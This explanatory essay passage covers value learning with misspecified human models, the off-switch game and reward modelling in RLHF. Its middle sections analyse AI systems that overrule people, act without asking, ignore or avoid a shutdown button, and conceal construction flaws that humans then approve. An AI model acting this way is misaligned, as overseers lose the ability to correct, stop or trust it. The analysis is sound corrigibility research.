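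Hong and colleagues give an example in which a small error in the human model leads to a large error in the inferred preference. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ is close to 0 for people who like low numbers and close to 1 for people who like high ones. For people with θ below 0.001, the Boltzmann formula understates the chance of picking a number in one tiny window by a factor of a billion. If the window is at 0.9 and is a trillionth wide, these people still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the formula describes them almost perfectly. But if the system sees one of them make a single choice, and that choice is 0.9, it wrongly infers that the person likes high numbers. This happens only if the window contains the observed choice. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice.

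Their second theorem gives a limit on the error under further conditions:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model

The average on the right covers the situations the person actually meets. One condition is that exactly one reward function fits the data best under the true human model. The other is "strong log-concavity", with c measuring its strength. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive cannot become more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes them switch back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, although many of the biases they tried seem to satisfy it.

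The formula is reassuring only when the human model is already quite good. The lift example meets the formula's conditions if the habit acts as a constant push towards the lift. Suppose the stairs are actually worth 1 more than the lift, and the system considers values of g from −1 to 1. The squared error then cannot exceed 4. The system's estimate of 0.85 has a squared error of 3.4. The formula's limit is above 4, so it doesn't rule out any estimate in the system's range.

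Hong and colleagues also derive upper limits on the error in the human model for particular biases, including short-sightedness. They represent short-sightedness with a discount rate γ, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay, so a short-sighted person has a low γ. The limit is proportional to the gap between the assumed and true rates, but the multiplier can be very large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed rate of 0.99 and a true rate of 0.95, the limit is 320. By comparison, the error was 0.40 in the lift example, where the system got the preference backwards.

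The experimental results are more encouraging than the formulas. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or were too short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the human model was small. The same held in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad and the system must infer where the pad is. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into the assumed human model, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate, and a small error in the model never caused a disastrous error in the reward.

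This is good evidence that improving a human model tends to help, at least in simple tasks. It is weaker evidence about human values, because the unknown reward was a single number and the researchers knew the right answer. They also improved the model by blending in a copy of the players' real behaviour. Designers can get such a copy by training a predictor, but Q has to cover every candidate reward function, so they can blend the copy in this way only if they know how the same people would play if the pad were somewhere else.

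### The default model compared with the right one

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much worse a system performs when it uses the standard Boltzmann model for people with known biases. They simulated the people because there is no independent record of real people's reward functions. Any survey or test of what real people want would need its own assumption about which biases had affected the answers.

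Chan and colleagues produced the biases by altering the equation that a rational planner uses to calculate the value of each situation. Some simulated people overrated their control over chance events or expected good luck, some felt losses more strongly than gains, and others looked only a few steps ahead. The main tests used 20 random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions. Each inference was scored by its log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the system finally gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and a system that gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score 4.16.

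Inferring rewards from biased people's behaviour with a Boltzmann model (β = 10) could be worse than ignoring that behaviour and keeping the prior. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they consider. The Boltzmann model assumes that they considered both, so it infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. A system that kept its prior would have remained uncertain about their relative value.

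Knowing the right kind of bias recovered much of the loss, even when the system had its strength wrong. In many cases, a system that knew people were short-sighted, but not by how much, did far better than one using the Boltzmann model. Modeling the wrong form of short-sightedness also helped, for instance assuming steep discounting when the person really ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that more accurate human models lead to more accurate inferred rewards. The two papers differ in tone mainly because Chan and colleagues started from the model in common use and found it far from good enough.

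They also found, surprisingly, that biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, provided the system has the right model of the bias. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, so watching them yielded only 0.004 units of information about it, out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead swung off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, which yielded 0.70 units. The damage to value learning therefore comes from a mismatch between the person and the model, and not necessarily from the person's irrationality.

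### What each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate assume the system has unlimited data. They ask which differences between the assumed and the real human are guaranteed to be harmless for every possible reward function, rather than harmless on average. They use two standards of harmlessness. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stronger requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order, which matters because a real AI rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

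| Assumed human model | Best policies still right | Whole ranking still right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person trades reward off against keeping their behaviour random) | In some cases with no simple description | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

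The Boltzmann model does fairly well here because it tolerates random mistakes around the right choice. Someone who takes the best option nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, but the system still learns which policies are best for them. The guarantee doesn't cover the office worker, the person at the café door, or Alice, who waits on eight days out of nine, because their regular mistakes lead them to take the worse option most often.

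None of the standard models of the human tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics, meaning a wrong assumption about what the person's actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. The paper shows that however small the mistake in the discount rate or the dynamics, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one will be below 0.5.

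The paper explains the discount result with a choice between going straight to a destination and stopping on the way. If we add numbers, going straight might be worth 0, while stopping gives a reward of −94 immediately and 100 one step later. The person's discount rate is 0.90, so stopping is worth −94 + 90 = −4 to them and they go straight. A system that assumes a rate of 0.95 would calculate −94 + 95 = 1 and expect the person to stop. Because the person goes straight, the system rejects the true reward function and looks for one that makes stopping worth −4 at a rate of 0.95.

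Many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. In one of them, stopping brings a reward of 91 at once and a penalty of 100 later. With the model's discount factor of 0.95, stopping is worth 91 − 95 = −4, which exactly fits the person's choice not to stop. With the person's own discount factor of 0.90, stopping is worth 91 − 90 = 1, so under this reward function it is the better choice, even though the person turned it down. If the two factors differed by 0.001 instead of 0.05, the same reversal would need rewards fifty times larger. A smaller mistake therefore requires a more extreme reward function to do the same harm, but a guarantee for all reward functions has to cover the extreme ones too.

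A similar result holds for dynamics. Someone who steps to the right on a slippery floor might end up directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. One reward function gives 1 for every outcome. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves identically under either. On a dry floor, where a step to the right always goes directly right, the first reward function gives 1 for that step and the second gives −1. A system that mistakes one floor for the other may therefore learn the opposite of what the person wants.

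The dynamics that matter here are the ones the person acts on. The system in the café case gets these wrong when it assumes that the person knows about the locked door. A more accurate world model doesn't correct this error, and can make it worse if Q represents the person as knowing everything in P.

Skalse and Abate also prove that for continuous human models, including the Boltzmann formula, a tiny change in observed behaviour can correspond to a reversal of values. The simplest case is someone who is nearly indifferent. A person who prefers the stairs by 0.001 behaves almost the same as one who prefers the lift by 0.001, although they rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate say that this case alone is not too worrying. But ruling out small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave only tiny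 differences between the available choices.

These theorems can hold alongside the encouraging result from Hong and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. Skalse and Abate object that a small distance between reward parameters means little, since two reward functions can be numerically close and rank policies in opposite orders. They add that in most real problems the data don't single out one best-fitting reward function, which Hong and colleagues assume. But the kind of guarantee Skalse and Abate want fails if there is a single counterexample, however contrived. They accept that some guarantees might hold if the candidate reward functions are limited, as long as the true one is still included.

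Hong and colleagues are probably closer to the truth for narrow tasks with a few sensible candidate answers, such as finding a landing pad. Skalse and Abate's results are more relevant to learning human values in general, where nobody can write a short list that is sure to contain the right answer. Neither paper gives a reason to expect good results from a model that is systematically wrong about most of what a person does.

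### When a wrong β does little harm

The Boltzmann formula always multiplies β by a value, so a system that has β wrong can compensate by scaling all the values by the same factor. If the office worker's choices give g = 0.85 at β = 1, they give 0.42 at β = 2 and 8.5 at β = 0.1. The ranking is the same each time, so no positive β would have corrected the worker's apparent preference for the lift.

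Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a limit on the loss caused by assuming the wrong β. Their system chooses the settings in which a person demonstrates a task, so as to learn a reward function that also works in new settings. They show that a person with a different β behaves exactly like a person with the assumed β whose reward function is multiplied by the true β divided by the assumed one. The system, like the person, mixes some randomness into its behaviour, so a reward function with the wrong scale makes it too random or not random enough. More demonstrations do not remove the loss from the wrong β, which is at most proportional to the square of (true β ÷ assumed β − 1). The limit on this loss is therefore 25 times lower when the ratio is 1.1 than when it is 1.5.

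The scale of a person's inferred values also matters whenever an AI weighs them against something measured separately, such as a cost in money or another person's values. Someone whose β is twice what the system assumes would seem to care twice as much about everything.

The rescaling also works only if β is the same in every situation. Suppose someone chooses flats carefully, with β = 2, and snacks carelessly, with β = 0.5, and in each case the better option is worth 1 more. A system that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 2 for flats and 0.5 for snacks. It still ranks the options correctly within each pair, but it treats the choice of flat as four times as important as the choice of snack, when the two matter equally. If it had to give up the better option in one pair to secure the better option in the other, it could choose wrongly.

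### Noticing that behaviour does not fit

A system with a wrong human model will sometimes see people do things its model gave a very low probability, and it can treat this as a sign that the model is failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) builds this into the planning system of a small flying robot that has to avoid a walking person. The robot predicts the person's path by assuming that they are taking the shortest route to a known goal, with Boltzmann noise. The paper uses β to express how well the model is currently working, rather than how rational the person is.

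The robot considers about ten values of β and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule each time the person moves. A direct step towards the goal makes high values more probable, and a step that is unlikely under the model makes low values more probable. At a low β, the robot predicts that the person could go almost anywhere, so it gives them more room. It also gives older evidence less weight, because a model that fails in one part of a room may work well in another.

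Confidence falls much faster than it recovers, which is sensible for collision avoidance. If β can only be 10 or 0.05, and the choice is between a good step and one that is worse by 1, the worse step has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under β = 10 and 49% under β = 0.05. A single bad step multiplies the odds in favour of low confidence by more than 10,000. A single good step only about doubles the odds in favour of high confidence, so without any fading it would take 14 good steps to make up for the bad one.

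Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated robot. They compared the adaptive robot with one that fixed β at 10 and one that fixed it at 0.05.

| What the robot did not know | Distance from the person | Time to reach the robot's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Safe for all three robots | Inferring β cost little or nothing |
| There was a coffee spill in the person's path | Adaptive robot kept farther away than both others | Adaptive robot was faster than both others |
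| The person would walk back to the start after two known goals | Similar for all three | Adaptive robot was several seconds faster than both others |

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same idea to a robot's safety margins. It keeps a running estimate of β with a Bayes filter that mixes a little of the original belief back in at each step. When the estimate drops, the robot guards against a wider range of human actions.

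This method detects behaviour that is unlikely under every explanation the system considers. In the walking tests, the flying robot considered only one or two possible destinations for the person, so a detour around a spill stood out at once. A system trying to learn values usually has many more candidate reward functions, and the more it has, the more mistakes it can explain as preferences. If the robot also considered that the person might enjoy curved paths, the detour would fit that hypothesis and confidence would stay high.

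This kind of monitoring can miss errors like those in the earlier examples, or catch them late. The office worker's choices fit the false reward function perfectly, so β gives no warning. In the café case, a liking for walks explains the trip about as well as anything could. In the procrastination simulation, the Optimal version used much the same method, estimating its noise level from the data, but the warning came only on the ninth day. For most of the time before that, Alice's waiting looked like the consistent behaviour of someone who didn't care.

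An agent with a separate world model could run a stronger test by comparing the behaviour P predicts with the behaviour Q predicts under its best-fitting reward function. This test would use everything the agent knows about people, and the agent could run it without waiting for surprising behaviour. But it also fails for the office worker, because P and Q both predict that the worker takes the lift 70% of the time.

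A low β indicates that the model predicts the person's behaviour poorly, but not why. The person may be avoiding a spill, heading somewhere unknown, or confused. A flying robot doesn't need to know which, because keeping its distance is a good response in all three cases. A system that learns values responds to a low β by learning less from that behaviour and staying closer to its prior. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that this is often better than confidently misreading the behaviour, but the system still doesn't learn what the person wants.

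Comparing behaviour across situations can reveal some hidden errors. If the office worker takes the stairs on most mornings and the lift on most evenings, a system that assumes a constant preference will have a single estimate that fits neither pattern. It can then conclude that something is wrong with its model, but three explanations fit the record equally well. The evening choices could be a tired person's habit, the morning choices could be a dutiful person's attempt to seem fit, or the worker could really prefer stairs in the morning and lifts in the evening.

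## When does a wrong human model make an AI assistant misread or overrule people?

An assistant uses its human model, Q, to decide which options to offer an office worker, when to help and whether to follow an instruction. If it misjudges what the worker wants, it can therefore change what they face next, which a system that only watches can't do. In the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, Q is the assumption that people play their part perfectly.

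Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented this line of work in June 2016 at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Participants then looked for cases in which the design breaks. A forum user called orthonormal described three of them in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning vs. Irrational Human Preferences*, which is dated 18 June 2016 on GreaterWrong. The user accepts that an assistant can still find the right reward function if people are only noisy or slightly biased, but objects that it keeps assuming people play optimally even when its world model, P, shows that they don't.

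### Three ways to misread a person

In the first example, a person has circular preferences. When offered two options at a time, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered all three, they choose A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The AI considers two reward functions equally likely. Both assign 0 to A. One assigns 10 to B and 5 to C, and the other reverses those two values. Showing all three options carries a penalty of 1.

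A perfect player would pick their favourite from B and C alone, so the AI never shows A and avoids the penalty for showing it. The person picks B, and the AI concludes that B is worth more. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, that single choice moves the odds from even to about 148 to 1. If the AI had shown all three options many times, the person would have picked C half the time and B a third of the time, and the same formula would have led the AI to conclude that C is worth more. The AI's choice of menu therefore determines which "values" it finds. The alternative preferred in the post is for the AI to stay uncertain and keep looking for other evidence about what the person wants.

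In the second example, someone wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The AI knows the solution, and P includes the fact that the person will give up without help. Under Q, however, the person plays optimally and so can solve the puzzle alone. When they give up, the AI infers that they didn't want to solve it. If giving a hint carries any penalty for the AI, it never gives one, because Q implies that anyone who wanted the solution would have found it. As in the example of the walk to the closed café, the AI misreads the person's ignorance, but here it could have corrected that ignorance with a hint.

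In the third example, an AI builds a house. It can build openly, which produces a flawless house 80% of the time, or it can build in a way that reliably hides any flaws. The person then approves the house or has it torn down. An openly built house is worth 10 if approved, and any rejected house is worth 0. The AI doesn't know how the person feels about concealment. An approved house built with concealment is worth −100 to someone who hates concealment and +11 to someone who likes it.

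Whether the AI should conceal the flaws and see what happens, as the post advises, depends on how many houses it will build. Suppose the AI thinks the person is equally likely to hate or like concealment. Under Q, a person who hates it will reject the house and a person who likes it will approve, so one concealed build scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. An open build scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. The concealed build scores 2.5 less, but the AI learns from it which kind of person it is dealing with. It can then expect 11 on each later house if the person likes concealment and 8 if not, an average of 9.5, which is 1.5 more than always building openly. The test is therefore worthwhile only if at least two more houses follow.

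Real people approve houses whose flaws they can't see. The AI takes the approval as proof that the person likes concealment, so it conceals flaws from then on. Over ten houses, it expects a total of 91 instead of 80, but the total is −1,000 if the person actually hates concealment.

If an agent also uses P to predict the approval, the test is worth running even if no later houses follow. Under the two-model score described earlier, the agent expects with certainty to hear "yes" and will take it to mean that the person likes concealment, so a single concealed build scores 11.

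### Why an AI would let someone switch it off

In these examples the AI misreads what people do, but people also give orders, the most important of which is to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when an assistant would accept that order. The AI has a plan but doesn't know its value to the human, U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either lets it proceed or switches it off.

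If the human is rational, they allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. So if the AI waits, good plans go ahead and bad ones don't, which means waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The same argument shows that free information never hurts a decision-maker.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 or −2 with equal probability. Acting at once scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. Deferring to a rational human scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the AI waits. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, they let a good plan through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

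value of deferring = 0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−2) = 5 − 6e

This exceeds 4 only while e is below 1/6. If an AI thinks people err more often than that, it will calculate that going ahead without asking is better. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the decision as a choice between trusting the AI's own belief and trusting the human.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human's error rate differ for good and bad plans. In its example, wrongly stopping a good plan loses 10, while wrongly allowing a bad one loses 2. The AI therefore stops deferring to someone who blocks more than 20% of good plans, even if they never let a bad one through. It has no reason to bypass someone who approves everything, because asking them leads to the same result as acting. So an AI that expects large gains from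 its plans will overrule cautious people much sooner than careless ones.

The AI's confidence matters as much as the human's error rate. Keeping the values at +10 and −2, the limit on e falls quickly as the AI becomes surer that the plan is good:

| AI's probability that the plan is good | Highest human error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

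Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that an AI certain of U finds it best to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Sometimes the AI is right not to wait. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch.

They also analyse a human who follows the Boltzmann formula. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

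σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrides the AI's best guess)

The slope measures how fast the human's probability of approving rises as the plan gets better. The second term is the loss the AI would expect if the switch went off at random, such as from a lightning strike. The AI defers only if the first term is larger than the second, so it must be uncertain about the plan's value, and the human must be more likely to approve better plans.

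The Boltzmann assumption implies that people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. At β = 1, a person would wrongly stop the +10 plan about once in 22,000 times and wrongly allow the −2 plan 12% of the time. Deferring to them has an expected score of 4.88, so the AI waits for their decision. But toddlers and frightened adults make mistakes in important decisions too, and an AI whose human model allowed for this would defer less.

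Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more plans to choose from.

### The choice between obedience and accuracy

In the example, the AI stops asking when the human's error rate is above 1/6, which is also the rate above which it would disagree with a "stop". If the human errs with probability e and says "stop", the plan is still good with probability e, so carrying it out is worth 10e − 2(1 − e) = 12e − 2, which is positive exactly when e is above 1/6. At an error rate of 20%, the AI would still value a plan the human has just rejected at +0.4.

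This creates a dilemma for whoever designs the human model. Suppose people really err 20% of the time. If Q's error rate is set to zero, the AI always waits for permission. The immediate loss is small, since deferring is really worth 3.8 and acting is worth 4. But the AI also treats each answer as proof of what the person wants. When someone approves a plan without noticing a harmful side effect, the AI concludes that they don't mind the side effect, or that they like it. The house example is an extreme case of this. If Q has the right error rate, the AI learns the right amount from each answer, but it also has a reason to act without asking.

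*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) provides direct evidence for the learning half of the dilemma. A robot that wrongly assumes a person's demonstrations are rational infers their reward function poorly. When it learns how irrational the demonstrations are, it can ask the person to compare options instead, and its inference improves. But the same knowledge would make a robot less willing to let the person switch it off.

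Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that the dilemma doesn't disappear with more data. In their model, a human gives an order at every step, and the robot infers the human's reward function from the orders and then decides whether to comply. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys a rational human but does better by sometimes disobeying an irrational one. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that called for the best action. The robot eventually gained more from disobeying when the human was more irrational, but this took longer because the orders were worse evidence of the reward function.

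These results assume that the robot's models are right. Milli and colleagues then made them wrong in two ways. Misjudging how noisy the human was made no difference to a robot that used the cruder method of taking the best-fitting reward function, because the error only rescales the values, as a wrong β does. It did affect the theoretically best robot, which combines the orders with prior beliefs, because the assumed noise determines how much weight the orders get.

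Leaving out something the human cared about was worse than including something irrelevant. Suppose a navigation system knows only the time and cost of three routes, and the second route lies halfway between the others on both. The driver tells it to take the second route for the view. No weighting of time and cost makes that route better than both of the others, so the system treats the order as a mistake and picks another route. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots given irrelevant extra features became more obedient and still ended up outperforming blind obedience.

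Milli and colleagues use this difference to build a test. Their robot always obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have complied if that had been the first order it received. A robot of this type with the right features should almost always comply with a first order. If the robot often wouldn't have complied, it probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err towards obedience.

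### An order that looks like a slip

The driver's case shows that the human model doesn't have to be wrong for the AI to overrule someone. If none of the AI's candidate reward functions can explain an order, the allowance for human error will. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built several games around a fault of this kind. (AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.)

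In Carey's games, the AI can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. So the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI believes the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ, or either 2 or 54. The AI assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time, but it can learn only about θ from an order. An AI with the sign error prefers the risky route for either value of θ, so it treats every order to turn back as one of the human's rare mistakes.

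The fault and the bad value of θ coincide in 5% of games, which reduces the average payoff by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Since the payoff is never more than 2, the human is better off not playing. Carey asked which shutdown arrangements would change this.

| Arrangement | What the faulty AI does when the human wants it off | Can the human expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey the shutdown order | Ignores it | No |
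| Code forces the AI to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 on average |
| Code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids that place | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound AI | No, the average is zero |
| As above, but shutting down earns what the AI expected from carrying on, and avoiding the button costs it slightly | Shuts down | Yes |
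| The same, but avoiding the button earns it slightly more | Avoids the button | No |

The last two rows are the most worrying because the outcome depends on something designers are unlikely to control, such as whether the AI finds another use for the button's hardware.

Carey also found a flaw in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose the AI can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good action, predicts every choice correctly and passes the test. Then it takes over and performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the AI will never shut down. As in the case of the office worker whose choices fit the false reward function perfectly, correct predictions don't show that the AI understands what it is predicting.

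Carey's scenarios are artificial, and a sign error is a crude mistake. The scenarios don't refute the theorem about rational humans, which assumes that the AI has the right beliefs. But an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it is a poor safeguard if it works only when the AI's beliefs about values are sound.

### Longer games, costly questions and private knowledge

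The original game lasts one round, and asking the human has no downside. Both assumptions make the AI more willing to let the human switch it off. In a game of 100 rounds, an AI that proposes a plan and is told to switch off learns that this plan is bad. But it may have other plans, which it can't propose once it is off, so it drops the plan and stays on. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", largely fixes this, because an order to switch off then means that nothing else the AI could propose would be worth doing either.

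Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the main results also require free feedback. In the example with +10 and −2, asking is worth 1 − 6e more than acting, where e is the human's error rate. If people err 10% of the time, the difference is 0.4, so the AI will act without asking whenever the time or annoyance of a question reduces the payoff by more than that. Designers could keep the error rate low by having the AI ask only about simple steps, which people judge better than long plans. But the AI would then have to ask more questions, and a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be obedient but nearly useless.

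Garber and colleagues drop a different assumption, that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one of their games a person wants to delete some files. Their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only they know, and the AI has written code for one version or the other, which only the AI knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
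|---|---|---|
| Person has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Person has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 should accept. Always asking earns the pair 1 on average. They average 1.75, the most possible, if the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. So the best arrangement has the AI sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares their goals.

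Telling people more can make this worse. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks before running code. If they see the full number, the best arrangement is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The person can then infer from a question that the AI has written the other type, and the full number lets them judge exactly when to accept it. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, while the AI asks half as often. Garber and colleagues show that the same thing happens even if the person infers nothing from being asked, so that inference isn't the whole explanation.

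Nothing has gone wrong if the payoffs capture everything the person cares about, because the person gets more of what they want. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs may leave things out, and an AI that bypasses people to maximise an incomplete score is a reason for concern. They also prove that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. An assistant that keeps learning about someone gets closer to meeting that condition.

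### When the AI has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI generalized this point into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI lets people stop it because their decision gives it information, but that reason disappears once it has learned all it can from them. An AI that foresees this can also refuse to be switched off before then, collect the remaining information and act on its own conclusions.

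*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has wrongly learned that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. People hope it will let them switch it off because it is still unsure which colour they want. But it has no doubt that they want paperclips, so it asks for their favourite colour, is told "red" and starts making them.

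Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the source of much of the work on assistance games, replied in the same essay. He argued that the AI in the story must have started out giving zero probability to everything people actually want, and that no sensible designer would do that. In his view, an AI with a broad enough prior stays cautious and asks permission, and even if it ended up very slightly wrong, people would be far better off than relying on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule anyone can now write down will settle far from human values. According to the essay, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a model of human values that nobody can correct.

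A fixed human model makes that outcome quite likely, even with the broad prior Russell recommends. The system watching the office worker started at even odds and still became almost certain of the wrong answer, because it mistook habit for preference. An AI that confident would overrule anyone it thought capable of a mistake. Russell is right that an AI with a broad prior and an accurate account of human error would avoid that outcome, but few designers can count on having such an account.

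Defenders of assistance games reply more modestly that perfect obedience may be neither achievable nor desirable. People want an assistant that asks when it is really in doubt, and an AI that falls short of strict obedience may still be safe enough. The longer game supports this, because the AI there stays on against orders but drops the plan that the human rejected. Carey's faulty AI, by contrast, goes straight ahead with the worst plan. They behave differently because only the first AI has accurate beliefs about what the human's order means. Near-obedience is therefore a reasonable aim for an assistant that is uncertain about the right things, but a wrong human model can remove the doubts that would have made it stop.

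Carey proposes a small shutdown module rather than relying on those doubts. The module would be simple enough for people to verify its code, and it would override the rest of the system when it receives the order. The rest of the system must also have no reason to remove or avoid the module, even if its reward function, prior beliefs or list of possible actions is wrong. Carey thought such a system was feasible but did not build one. The games in which the AI goes around its own button suggest that giving the system no reason to remove or avoid the module is the harder requirement.

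## Where is the fixed human model in reward modelling?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant way to align language models with human values. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train a language model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The human model, Q, is the formula that connects the scores to the recorded choices.

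### The formula in the training objective

Developers usually take this formula from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the formula is

Pr(a rater prefers answer 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A rater is equally likely to pick either of two answers with the same score. A lead of 1 raises the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

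The formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1, as in the office worker example. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(r₁) gives 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Developers who use this formula therefore assume that raters see the true value of each answer and make only random mistakes, mostly when the two answers are about equally good.

Training can change every parameter in a reward model, which can have billions, but it can't change the formula that converts scores into predicted choices. Suppose seven out of ten raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The scores that fit best put the wrong answer ahead by 0.85, and more comparisons by the same raters wouldn't correct this.

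Developers normally check a reward model by testing whether it predicts preferences held out of training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this test can't expose a bias if the same population of raters supplied both sets of preferences. The paper is mainly about raters under sustained strain, but the argument applies to any bias raters share.

The formula also assumes that one set of scores fits everybody. Pooling the raters produces a reward model for the average rater. *PEBS* (2026) notes that this average may not resemble any real rater. No set of scores can fit circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that these arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. It also cites a proof that identifying the types of rater in a group requires rankings of three or more answers,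 not just pairwise comparisons.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. It keeps the same formula. RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original language model. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the policy that best balances reward against this penalty:

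π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ λ) ÷ Z

π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y, π(y) is the new probability, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ ln[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)] + λ ln Z. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

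Pr(a rater prefers y₁) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ(ln[π(y₁) ÷ π₀(y₁)] − ln[π(y₂) ÷ π₀(y₂)])))

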